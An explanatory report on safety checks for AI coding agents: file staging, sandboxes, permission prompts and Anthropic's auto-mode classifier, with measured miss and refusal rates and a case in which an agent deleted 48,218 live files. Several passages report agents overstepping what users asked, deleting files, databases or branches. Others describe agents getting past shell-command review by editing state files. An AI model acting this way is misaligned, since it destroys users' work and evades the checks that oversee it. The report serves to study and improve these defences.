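
Zhong and colleagues first tested whether an agent would notice harm that was not visible in the command itself. They prepared 11 small projects, each with a routine command that also did something destructive. For example, a code formatter deleted documentation, and a packaging command deleted the source code. In three tasks, the agent could have found the problem by reading one script. In five, the destructive step was behind a build file or a longer chain of scripts. In the other three, it was inside a compiled program with no source code. The agent, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6, was not told to look for destructive changes.

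With YoloFS, the agent undid the damage on its own in 8 of the 11 tasks. In one, a code style checker deleted two files. The agent reasoned that this was unusual for such a tool and returned to the earlier snapshot.

In the other three, it read the list of changes and accepted them:

| Task | What the command did | How the agent judged it |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy the project | Copied the source code to a staging folder and deleted the original | Normal for a deployment |
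| Install dependencies | Replaced two settings files with production defaults | Safe and expected |
| Fix the configuration | Reset two configuration files | Expected fixes |

The real files were still intact in these three tasks because YoloFS had only staged the changes, and the user could reject them. The test involved no human reviewers, so it doesn't show whether a user would have done so. Each change looks like something the task might require, and a busy person could easily have made the same mistake as the agent.

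Without YoloFS, Claude Code and Copilot each let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks and asked the user in the other. Gemini CLI let it happen in nine and failed to run the command in two. Codex asked for permission in all 11, but its prompts showed only the command, so Zhong and colleagues don't count them as protection.

The difference between 10 damaged projects and none is convincing even with so few tasks. The figure of 8 out of 11 is less likely to carry over to everyday work. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code so that the agent could easily check them, and a missing file is far more noticeable in a project that small than among the thousands of changes a large build can make. Because every task contained real harm, the experiment can't show how often an agent would undo a change that the user wanted.

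A second test addressed part of that concern with 112 routine tasks. Each required one file operation, such as copying, deleting or searching, on a path inside the project, outside it or reached through a link. An automated user approved every request and chose not to be asked again wherever possible.

| | Tasks completed | User decisions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
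| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 |

The paper describes YoloFS as matching the baseline success rate of 99%, and its one-point lead over Claude Code alone is about one task. Decisions fell by more than half. Nearly all of the drop came from work inside the project, where Claude Code alone needed 0.8 decisions per task and YoloFS needed none. YoloFS can proceed without asking there because the changes are reversible.

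Codex needed as few decisions as YoloFS and completed every task, so on this measure YoloFS has no advantage over a sandbox with a writable workspace. With YoloFS, though, the user can still undo changes in that workspace. The count includes only decisions that the agent had to wait for, so it leaves out the review at the end of a session. That review could be considerable work after a long session, and the experiment doesn't show how carefully people would do it.

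### Leaked secrets and the limits of Git

Staging can restore a file but can't undo a leak. Once a process has read an access key, it can send the key over the network. If the key appears in the command's output, the harness also passes it to the model. Restoring an earlier snapshot doesn't remove those copies, so the owner's only remedy is to replace the key. YoloFS therefore asks for permission before a sensitive read instead of relying on undoing it later. By default, though, it lets commands read anything inside the project, so a password file there needs its own rule.

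The same applies to any effect beyond the disk. YoloFS would not have held back the request that deleted PocketOS's database, because the deletion happened on Railway's servers.

Developers can already use Git to see what has changed in their code since the last saved version and to restore earlier versions. This works well for tracked source files, but Git doesn't cover untracked ones. It also stores the project's history in `.git`, an ordinary folder that an agent's command can delete along with the files Git is meant to protect. Zhong and colleagues point out that extending Git to everything an agent can reach would be slow, because Git has to scan folders for changes and store copies of what it finds.

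Other existing tools come closer, but each has drawbacks. Some file systems, such as ZFS, can take snapshots of whole folders, but a rollback may also remove changes the user has made since the snapshot, and adopting one means moving existing data to a new disk format. OverlayFS, a standard part of Linux, keeps changes in a separate layer, and other developers have used it to stage agents' work. But it records only the combined result of all commands unless the harness adds a new layer after each one. In Zhong and colleagues' test, that approach failed at about 50 snapshots, which a long session could easily exceed.

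### The loss of 48,218 files

In September 2026, a developer described on Reddit how Claude Code had deleted most of a live project. The post is no longer online, and the account below follows press reports of it.

According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the developer had 11 repairs for a collection of programs that analysed historical stock options. The agent was to work on copies, test the repairs and leave the original files alone. Ten went smoothly. The eleventh required a fresh copy of the project for testing, which the developer called a mirror.

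TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that the project's script could not refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote a script to clear out the old mirror. It contained 7,332 ordinary files and 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that lead to other folders elsewhere on the computer. These junctions led to the developer's live files.

The agent's script included a safeguard against following links, but it didn't work. According to *AI dostala přístup k počítači*, on the Czech news site volny.centrum.cz, the safeguard missed the junctions because it looked for symbolic links, which are a different kind of link. TechRadar writes that it protected the linked folders themselves but not the folders inside them. Either way, the script went through the junctions and deleted what it found. It removed 55,550 files in 103 seconds, including 48,218 from the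 live project.

They included the part of the `.git` folder that holds the contents of saved versions. Git could still list 7,221 file names but could not restore any of the files. The developer had no proper copy on GitHub. Unlike most agents in Zhong and colleagues' reports, this one noticed the damage and reported it immediately.

The instruction to leave the originals alone was clear, and the agent apparently tried to follow it. It was wrong about where the folders led. What each check could have done about that depends partly on where the live files were, which the press reports don't mention:

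| Check | Live files inside the working directory | Live files outside it | Available on native Windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text filter | Asks the user at best | Asks the user at best | Yes |
| Workspace sandbox | Allows the deletion | Blocks the deletion of live files | In Codex, but not in Claude Code |
| Staging with YoloFS | Holds the deletion back | Asks about the live folder, then holds the deletion back | No |

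The harness would have received a command to run a Python script, which a text filter for the usual deletion commands would not have matched. An allowlist without Python would have triggered a prompt, but a user who had just asked for a new mirror would have had little reason to refuse. Even reading the script might not have helped, because it targeted the correct folder and contained a safeguard. The danger came from the junctions on the disk, which a text filter doesn't examine.

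A workspace sandbox would have permitted every deletion if the session's working directory contained both the mirror and the live project. If the live files were outside that directory, the sandbox should have stopped the script as soon as the script went through a junction, because the operating system checks permission for the file that a process actually reaches.

However, the developer would have had to change the setup to use Claude Code's sandbox, which works on macOS, Linux and WSL2, a Linux environment that runs inside Windows. Anthropic states that Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed on native Windows. The company's earlier documentation described native Windows support as planned.

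Codex has a sandbox for native Windows, and by Wiesen's account it took some effort to build because the existing Windows options didn't fit. The built-in application sandbox suits programs whose needs are known in advance, but a coding agent may run anything. Windows also has a disposable virtual machine, but it would have separated the agent from the user's real project, and it isn't available on home editions.

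OpenAI therefore built its own sandbox. Codex runs commands under a separate Windows account, with a restriction that allows a write only if both the account and at least one identity on a short list have permission to change the file. The list includes an identity created for the sandbox, which Codex gives write access to the workspace and any other folders the user has chosen. Firewall rules block the account's network access. Setup requires administrator rights, so OpenAI provides a weaker version for users without them.

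Codex's sandbox write-protects the top-level `.git` folder, so it might have preserved part of the project even if the live files were inside the workspace. Git could then have restored the files it tracked. But the surviving index listed only 7,221 paths, while 48,218 files were deleted. Some of the deleted files were presumably Git's own, but unless most of them were, Git did not track many of the developer's files. Reddit users gave good advice to push the project to GitHub regularly, but that too would have saved only what was in Git.

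**Staging.** YoloFS would have handled this accident best. It would have recorded the deletions only in its table of changes, so all the live files, including the `.git` folder, would have survived wherever they were stored. After the command, the agent would have received a list of tens of thousands of unexpected deletions. It would very probably have returned to the previous snapshot, since it noticed the actual damage without such a list.

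But YoloFS is a research system for two versions of the Linux kernel, and the accident happened on Windows. Claude Code's /rewind command doesn't restore files deleted by a shell command. Reddit users suggested recovery software or Shadow Copy, a Windows feature that can keep older versions of files, but TechRadar doesn't report whether either recovered any files. For a Claude Code user working directly on Windows, the dependable protection was a full backup that the agent's commands could not reach.

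## Approval by a person or by a classifier

Whether an agent's deletion inside the project is a mistake depends on what the user requested. The person or model that approves an action can compare it with that request. Sandboxes and staging can't identify such mistakes, and no file permission or command pattern contains the user's request.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case from the company's incident log in which a user asked an agent to clean up old branches. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those that matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. The same command would have been correct if the user had named the shared branches and asked for their deletion. A fixed rule treats both cases alike, so it either permits the mistake or blocks legitimate work.

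To judge a command well, an approver has to know what the user wants and what the command will do. Users know what they want, but they often learn little about the command's effect from the approval prompt. A classifier has to infer what the user wants from the conversation, and it usually can't observe the command's effect either.

### How people respond to prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). The company reported 93% in March. It attributes these rates largely to approval fatigue, the tendency to stop looking closely at requests after approving many of them.

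A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. If nearly all the commands are harmless, an attentive user will approve nearly all of them. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts a job, which suggests that they do engage with proposals they can easily understand. (A plan also invites disagreement about the approach, while a command to run the tests doesn't.)

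Many users avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that turns them off, and 62% of users have at some point used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command. Automatic approval was a factor in 80 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected. They note that without it, a user can face hundreds of prompts in one session.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced users of Claude Code turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Some of these users may be supervising the work as a whole instead of each command.

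Reading an approval prompt closely doesn't help much if the prompt omits what matters. Zhong and colleagues found that in 31 of the reports, an approval prompt had shown the command but not its effect on files. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises everything in the script. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in real products show the raw command on a single line. Prompts for file edits are more informative when they show a diff, which lists the lines the edit would remove and add.

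### The study with 1,053 testers

Anthropic tested whether people notice a dangerous command when the permission prompt shows it. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in an artificial environment. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The underlying command stayed the same, so approving the prompt did no harm.

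The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of them blocked, and the remaining counts follow from the totals:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Fatigue explains only part of the testers' low block rate, since they blocked only about 17% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Their rate fell to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's stayed flat. Part of that decline may reflect people who click quickly, because they reach a fiftieth prompt sooner. Anthropic doesn't explain how the vendor chose when to show the dangerous prompt.

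The study probably underestimates how well people do in their own jobs, because the testers had no stake in the code or the outcome. The commands were also obviously dangerous, which favours a classifier because recognising them takes little knowledge of the project. The comparison leaves out false refusals, so a program that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic was also testing its own product, a week before making it the default.

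Still, a gap of 75 percentage points is hard to dismiss. The study is good evidence that people who click through prompts out of habit stop very little, but much weaker evidence about an engineer who receives one prompt a day and knows it concerns the production database.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, comparable to deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

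This comparison is less convincing because users chose the mode themselves. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode when he works on production infrastructure and checks each call by hand. If many users do the same, manual sessions will contain more production work, and so more opportunities for serious harm, even if manual review is no worse than auto mode.

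### How auto mode decides

Anthropic released auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview. The launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, still recommended using it in isolated environments. On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on plans including Pro, Max and Team. In current versions, terminal and VS Code sessions start in auto mode on every plan unless a setting selects another mode.

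Anthropic's documentation gives the order in which Claude Code handles each action:

1. It applies the user's own deny, ask and allow rules, except the very broad allow rules that auto mode drops.
2. It runs read-only actions and edits to files in the working directory without review. Changes to certain protected paths are an exception and go to the classifier. The first time a built-in tool reads outside the working directory, Claude Code asks the user.
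3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests and file changes outside the project.
4. If the classifier allows the action, Claude Code runs it. Otherwise it refuses the call and usually gives the model the name of the rule that the action broke.

Edits inside the project skip review because, in Anthropic's view, users can check them through version control. This keeps routine coding fast, but the classifier offers no protection when the model uses a built-in tool to overwrite an untracked file in the project.

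When Claude Code sends an action for review, the classifier receives the user's messages, the project's CLAUDE.md instructions, and the agent's tool calls other than simple lookups. It doesn't receive the text the agent writes between calls, so the agent can't use that text to persuade it to make a bad decision. It also doesn't receive the results of tool calls, because a web page or file could contain hostile instructions. A separate program scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious content.

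When an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, these omissions prevent the classifier from determining whether the agent found it in a list or made it up. The classifier's input includes any script that the agent wrote during the session, because the text was part of a tool call, but not a script that came with the project, even if the agent has just read it.

Anthropic also tested the classifier with other combinations of inputs. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made it worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. Removing the user's messages produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had clearly asked for. The user's request therefore matters mainly as a reason to allow an action.

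The March version of the classifier had two stages. The first gave a one-word verdict, with an instruction to block when in doubt. Claude Code ran any action that this stage allowed. If the verdict was to block, the same model received the same input again, with an instruction to reason carefully before deciding. Most actions needed only the quick first stage.

**How a request counts as permission.** The classifier applies rules written in ordinary prose. Some are absolute, such as the one against sending private data to outsiders. Most allow an action if the user has specifically asked for it. Anthropic explains that a request to clean up the repository doesn't authorise a force-push, which overwrites the shared history, but "force-push this branch" does. This permission normally covers one action, so the next force-push needs a new request.

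Users can also set limits in conversation, such as telling the agent not to deploy until they have reviewed the code. The classifier then blocks deployments that it would otherwise allow. But it rereads the limit from the conversation at each check, so it can lose the limit, as the agent can, when compaction removes the message that stated it. Anthropic recommends a deny rule when the user needs a guarantee.

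**Repeated refusals.** After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes. In March, an unattended run would end at that point because there was nobody to ask. Now the blocked action in an unattended run doesn't run, but the agent keeps working. This helps long jobs, but it removes a point where a persistently misguided agent would have had to stop.

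Rules written in prose can cover actions whose names nobody anticipated. One default rule is against deleting a stored resource, such as a database, that the agent didn't create and the user didn't name. PocketOS's agent was about to do that. The classifier would have had enough information to apply the rule even if nobody had known the name `volumeDelete` beforehand, though it might still have missed the request.

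The script that deleted 48,218 files would have been harder to judge, because its text didn't reveal where the junctions on the disk led.

### Anthropic's error rates

In March, Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The first contained 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees and was used to measure false refusals. The second contained 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent tried to help but went beyond what the user would have approved. The third contained 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. The intervals below are 95% Wilson intervals calculated from Anthropic's rounded figures.

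| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages | Interval for both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real calls | False refusals | 8.5% | 0.4% | 0.3% to 0.5% |
| 52 overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% | 9% to 30% |
| 1,000 artificial leaks | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% | 4.4% to 7.3% |

The middle interval is wide because 17% of 52 is only about nine misses. With *p* = 9/52, *n* = 52 and *z* = 1.96, the Wilson formula gives:

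(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*) = (0.210 ± 0.109) / 1.074

The limits are therefore 9.4% and 29.7%. The true rate could be one miss in eleven or nearly one in three.

Even this range holds only if the 52 cases are typical, which is doubtful. Each comes from a session in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so actions that nobody noticed are missing. Anthropic also used these cases to adjust the first stage and to choose what the classifier would see, so the classifier may do somewhat better on them than on new cases.

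The second stage nearly eliminates false refusals, but it also accounts for more than half of the missed overeager actions. Anthropic reports that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. One user had asked the agent to clean up a pull request (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push. Anthropic reworded the classifier's instructions to correct the problem, but every version it tried did more harm than good.

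The 17% figure deserves the most weight of the three because it concerns the most common source of real damage. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) collects 199 security incidents involving several kinds of AI agents. Of the 72 that caused harm in actual use, 62 had no attacker.

The August post has newer results, but none for real overeager actions. The safety firm Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the surroundings, such as whether a repository is public, the miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. In a set of attacks that Anthropic had never had access to, the classifier now blocked about half of those it had previously missed, but let through about 2% of those it had previously caught.

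Another firm, Trajectory Labs, tried to mislead agents with instructions planted in material they read. None of 720 attempts succeeded in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without any approval step, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the developer and blogger Willison (2026) accepts that a classifier is better than constant requests for confirmation. Willison also points out that 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study would still have run, and asks for more independent confirmation.

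### Why outside tests found more misses

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode within weeks of its release. They wrote 128 requests in which the user's general intention was clear but the exact targets or the risk were not. According to Machine Heart's summary, *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the agent had to clean up branches, cancel jobs, restart services or remove old build files. The targets the user had authorised were next to similar ones the user had not authorised.

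The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the unauthorised ones (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%). One reason is that 36.8% of all the changes were edits to project files, which skip review. When the agent lacked the expected command-line tool, it often edited the files that recorded the system's state instead. The file tools were therefore a way around the review of shell commands, just as the shell was earlier a way around rules on file tools.

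The classifier also erred on the 160 actions it did review, missing 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and refusing 31.9% of the authorised ones. Machine Heart reports that the miss rate was highest, at 94.4%, for requests concerning a single object and fell to 77.6% for the broadest requests. The classifier apparently responded more to how sweeping an action looked than to whether the user had authorised it.

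In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) expanded the small projects from the YoloFS experiment into 102 tasks in which a project's own tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a harmless version with the same request and command, but its tool did only its job. In auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and Claude Code refused the necessary command in 3.9% of the harmless versions.

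Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier instead of Anthropic's own model, so their figures don't exactly measure the standard product. A better model would still have had trouble telling the twins apart, because they differed in code that the classifier didn't receive.

SABER is a broader set of 682 shell tasks that covers many kinds of harm. In auto mode, 14.8% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 19.7% without any approval. The run without approval used a different harness, so the classifier may not account for the whole difference.

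The results differ mainly because the test cases require different knowledge:

| Dangerous cases | What the classifier had to know | Result in auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial leaks (Anthropic) | Where the data was going | 5.7% missed |
| Commands in the tester study (Anthropic) | That the command was dangerous | 11% missed |
| Real overeager actions (Anthropic) | How far the user's consent reached | 17% missed |
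| Ambiguous requests (Ji and colleagues) | Which of several similar targets the user meant | 81% missed |
| Harm inside a project's tool (Wu and colleagues) | What the tool's code does | 62.7% of tasks harmed |

The classifier did well when the danger was visible in the command and poorly when it depended on an unstated intention or unseen code. None of these numbers is a rate for everyday use. Ji and colleagues deliberately chose borderline requests, and they regard their result as compatible with Anthropic's 17% because the cases are so different. Their test also predates several changes to auto mode. But borderline requests do occur in ordinary work. For example, people who write "clean this up" seldom list what they want to keep.

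### Approving a command after a trial run

Wu and colleagues built Caper, an approval system that runs each command before judging it. Caper takes a snapshot of the agent's container, runs the command there with the network switched off, and records which files change, whether the command reads credentials, and which connections it attempts. A separate model receives a short report of these effects along with the user's request. Caper keeps the results if the model approves; otherwise, it restores the snapshot and gives the agent a reason.

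In one task, the user asked the agent to run a database migration, which changes how a database organises its data. The project's migration command also deleted three tables. Auto mode allowed it because the user had asked for that exact command. Caper's report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the approving model blocked the change. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration part.

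When Wu and colleagues replaced auto mode's classifier with Caper inside Claude Code, the share of hidden-harm tasks that ended in harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. On SABER, it fell from 14.8% to 10.0%. Both systems used the same agent and approving model, so the improvement comes from the new approval procedure rather than a more capable model.

Caper's advantage is greatest in avoiding false refusals. In Wu and colleagues' own harness, the approving model blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins when it had the full conversation but no report of effects, and 1.0% when it also had the report. Asking the model to predict the effects from the command and the files it mentioned reduced harm about as much as giving it the report, but left false refusals at 61.8%.

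It also helped to have someone other than the agent judge the effects. With YoloFS, which gives the agent a list of changes after each command, the agent reversed something in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and 35.3% of the tasks still ended in harm. (That figure leaves out the user's final review, which could prevent more.)

With the trial run, approval took a median of 3.2 seconds, and the whole system cost about two cents per task. The main difficulty is work that needs the network. Like staging, a snapshot can't undo effects beyond the machine, so Caper has to block outside connections during the trial. That would have kept the PocketOS agent's request from reaching Railway, but it also interferes with commands that legitimately need to contact a server.

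### What to leave to a person

Anthropic recommends that users still review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Some of the engineers Vorwerck interviewed instead limit automatic approval when the agent communicates with others. One at the robotics company Nuro uses auto mode for all his coding but switches back to manual approval before sending comments on a colleague's work. Another, at Garner Health, has told the classifier not to approve messages to other people.

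Auto mode supports this division through ask rules. For example, a user can require a prompt before every `git push` and leave the rest to the classifier. A hook that inspects the full command is more thorough, because an ask rule misses some ways of writing the same push.

Users will probably also take each prompt more seriously if they see one only for a few important actions. The tester study supports this only modestly, since people missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session. A rare prompt will work better if it also shows the possible consequences. *Let the Agent Do It?* proposes that prompts indicate whether the user could undo the action. For a database deletion, the user would also need to know which database would be deleted and whether a backup exists elsewhere.

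## How layers combine

Reserving prompts for a few important actions makes sense only if other checks handle the rest. The usual reason for stacking checks is that each layer can catch what the last one missed. Whether a later check does so depends on whether it runs on the action and on what evidence each check has.

### Layers and duplicates

A layer is one of several checks that an action must pass. Suppose a user has a deny rule against `rm` and a hook that searches commands for `rm`. If the agent runs a project script that deletes files, both checks let it through because `rm` appears only inside the script. A sandbox would add more protection than the hook does, because it doesn't depend on the command's text.

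Checks that rely on the same evidence partly duplicate each other. A hook that parses commands carefully can still catch a command worded in a way that the rule's pattern doesn't match, but real layering requires checks that fail for different reasons.

It also requires every check to apply to the action. In Claude Code, an allow rule can approve a command before the classifier reviews it. A product can therefore have five checks but apply only one or two to a particular action.

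### The arithmetic of stacking

Let *m*<sub>A</sub> be the share of harmful actions that check A misses, *m*<sub>B</sub> the share that check B misses, and *ρ* the correlation between their misses. The share that gets past both is:

*m*<sub>A</sub>*m*<sub>B</sub> + *ρ* √(*m*<sub>A</sub>(1 − *m*<sub>A</sub>) *m*<sub>B</sub>(1 − *m*<sub>B</sub>))

If each check misses 20%, this comes to 0.04 + 0.16*ρ*. The figures below are illustrative and don't describe any product.

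| Correlation of the misses | Harmful actions that pass both checks | Share of A's misses that B catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent errors) | 4% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 (the same misses) | 20% | 0% |

Two checks can have correlated misses without sharing any code, because some cases are hard for both. Suppose three quarters of harmful actions are visible in the command and the rest are hidden in a script. Each check misses 4% of the visible actions and 68% of the hidden ones, which again makes 20% overall. Even if their errors are independent within each group, about 12% of all harmful actions pass both checks (0.75 × 0.04² + 0.25 × 0.68² ≈ 0.117), and nearly all of these are hidden. The second check mostly catches visible actions that the first already caught.

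Anthropic's study with 1,053 testers recorded both the tester's and the classifier's verdict on every dangerous command, so the correlation between their errors can be calculated. The testers missed 910 commands and the classifier missed 116. If the errors had been independent, both would have missed about 100 of the same commands, and the actual number was 110. The correlation was only 0.09, but with such unequal error rates it could not have exceeded 0.14. Commands that were hard for the classifier were apparently hard for people too, since the testers caught 14% of all the commands but only 5% of those that the classifier missed.

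The order of the two checks also changes how useful the second one looks. A weak second check adds little, even if it is independent of the first. The testers would have caught only that 5% if they had checked after the classifier, while the classifier would have caught 88% of what the testers approved.

**False refusals.** If either check can block an action, false refusals accumulate. Two checks that each wrongly refuse 1% of legitimate actions together refuse 1 − 0.99² = 1.99% if their errors are independent. Five such checks would refuse 4.9%. The total is smaller when errors overlap, so duplicate checks add fewer false refusals, but they also catch fewer harmful actions.

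All of this assumes that a single refusal blocks an action. In the March version of auto mode's classifier, the second stage could only cancel refusals, so this second check did not count as another layer.

### Which checks fail together

Nobody needs exact correlations to predict many of the joint failures. It is enough to sort the checks by their evidence:

| Evidence | Checks that use it | What it doesn't reveal |
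|---|---|---|
| File history | Read-before-edit rule | Whether an edit is good |
| Command text | Command filter, most hooks on shell commands, a person with a bare prompt | What the programs in the command do |
| Actual effects | Sandbox, staging | Whether the user wanted a permitted effect |
| The user's request | Classifier, a person who remembers the request | Effects that the command's text doesn't show |

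A command filter and a bare approval prompt are likely to fail together, because the person approving the command has little more information than the filter had. A filter and a classifier also tend to miss the same harm when it is inside one of the project's own scripts. Their results differ more when the command is plain but goes beyond the user's request, because only the classifier can compare the command with the conversation.

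A sandbox and staging both act on a command's actual effects. They work well together against file damage because staging protects the project folder, which the sandbox leaves open. If the sandbox allows a remote host, neither protects against a harmful request to it, because neither can take back a request that has left the machine.

The strongest pairing combines a check on a command's effects, such as a sandbox, with a check on the request, such as a classifier. The sandbox can stop a script from changing files elsewhere on the disk even if the classifier had no information about the script, and the classifier can stop an unwanted `git push` to a host that the sandbox allows.

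The read-before-edit rule and the command filter hardly form a pair at all, because an edit that meets one normally doesn't meet the other.

Auto mode deliberately tries to keep the evidence seen by its layers separate. Anthropic counts the program that scans tool results and the classifier as two layers of defence, and hostile text that gets past the scan never reaches the classifier directly. This helps against attacks, but when the agent goes too far without any attacker, the scan has nothing to find, and only the classifier, of the two, offers any protection.

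Layers may also fail together because they share a model. The classifier runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default, but if that model is unavailable, Claude Code often uses the session's own model instead. The agent and the classifier are then the same model with different instructions and input, and they could well misinterpret what a user meant in some of the same ways.

Giving a check more evidence can help as much as adding another check. Before a command that would discard any uncommitted work, Claude Code runs `git status` itself and gives the classifier the result, according to Anthropic. The result shows whether there is any uncommitted work to lose. This works only for commands that Claude Code recognises as destructive from their text.

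A good second layer can also be a way to repair damage rather than another check. UT Austin's *Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of teaching slides, reproduces the instructor's own Claude Code settings, which allow every shell command except about 20 that are well known to be disastrous. The instructor relies on committing and pushing all important work and reviewing the changes afterwards. These habits make it possible to repair damage from commands that the deny list misses, provided that the files are in Git. The instructor sensibly tells students not to start with these settings.

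### Precedence in Claude Code

Checks can disagree about an action, so a harness needs an order of precedence. Anthropic specifies one for Claude Code. For a shell command, the main steps are:

1. Hooks run. If one blocks the command, Claude Code refuses it, even if an allow rule covers it.
2. Claude Code checks the deny rules, which apply in every mode, and then the ask rules.
3. It applies the allow rules and the built-in read-only set, and leaves most other commands to the user in Manual mode or to the classifier in auto mode.
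4. If the sandbox is on, its limits apply while the command runs.

Deny rules also take precedence across settings files. If a user denies a command, a project's settings can't allow it, and neither user nor project settings can override an organisation's deny rule.

Several hooks can run on one call. When they return different decisions, Anthropic gives "deny" priority over "ask" and "ask" priority over "allow". In auto mode, a hook that returns "ask" normally sends the call to the user instead of leaving it to the classifier.

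Hooks have more power to restrict than to permit. A hook that returns "allow" can skip an ordinary prompt, but it can't override a deny rule or an ask rule. Neither a hook nor an allow rule can approve a recognised command to delete a critical folder, such as the home directory or the session's working directory. In auto mode, a user at the terminal gets a prompt with a two-minute countdown, and Claude Code refuses the deletion if nobody responds.

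A plugin can override this order if it contains a mod, which is code that can answer permission checks after the hooks have run. Anthropic notes that on a personal machine without an organisation's settings or login, a mod can approve a call that a deny rule or a hook has refused.

The sandbox acts last, but turning it on can affect earlier checks. Once a user enables it, Claude Code by default approves most sandboxed commands automatically, so in auto mode the classifier may not review them. According to Anthropic, the classifier still reviews a command that names network hosts beyond the allowed ones, and it can review sandboxed commands in sessions where Anthropic's servers do the reviewing.

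Turning on one layer can thus remove another, since commands that the sandbox approves automatically skip the classifier. This is reasonable for a command that might damage the rest of the computer, because the sandbox limits that damage anyway. But it is a poor choice for a command that deletes source files inside the project, because the sandbox permits the deletion and only hooks and text rules remain to stop it. A user who wants both layers can keep the sandbox and turn off its automatic approval.

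### One command through the whole order

Suppose a user has done that in an auto mode session at the terminal, then asks the agent to clear out old build files. The agent requests `npm run clean`, which runs the project's cleaning script. Because of an old mistake, the script deletes both the build folder and a folder of shared images next to the project.

| Check | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
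| Hook that blocks forced deletions | The command's text | No objection |
| Deny rule `Bash(rm *)` | The command's text | No match |
| Ask rule `Bash(git push *)` | The command's text | No match |
| Allow rule `Bash(npm run *)` | None, because auto mode drops this rule as too broad | Not applied |
| Classifier | The user's request and the command | Probably allows it |
| Sandbox | Each deletion as it happens | Permits the build folder, blocks the images |

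The hook, the deny rule and the classifier all miss the harm because nothing in `npm run clean` refers to the images. Ten more deny rules would not have helped. Only the sandbox catches it, because it is the only check here that works on the deletions themselves.

The images are still at risk because the model can request the partly failed command again outside the sandbox. In auto mode, the classifier decides on that request. It has already misclassified the command as harmless, and it still lacks both the script and the error message. It might apply a stricter standard to a request to leave the sandbox. If it doesn't, the command will run without the sandbox, the only layer that used different evidence.

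### Six harnesses compared

Zhong and colleagues' study, presented in September 2026, compares the guardrails of six harnesses. The table shows the defaults it reports:

| Harness | File tools in the project | File tools outside it | Built-in filter rules | Shell sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Ask before writing | Ask | Yes | Opt-in |
| Codex | Allow | Ask before reading, deny writing | Yes | On, with fallback |
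| OpenCode | Allow | Ask | Yes | None |
| Gemini CLI | Ask before writing | Deny | Yes | Opt-in |
| Cursor | Allow | Allow | No | On, with fallback |
| VS Code Copilot | Ask before writing | Deny | Yes | Opt-in |

"With fallback" means that the harness offers to rerun a failed command outside the sandbox.

Two rows need correcting against newer documentation. Claude Code asks before writing in the project only in Manual mode, which is no longer the default. Its sandbox was still off by default in October 2026. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, as of June 2026, states that Codex needs approval for edits outside the workspace, so they are no longer forbidden. It also lists Bubblewrap as the basis of the Linux sandbox, while the study lists Landlock. The other four rows come only from the study, and defaults in this field change within months.

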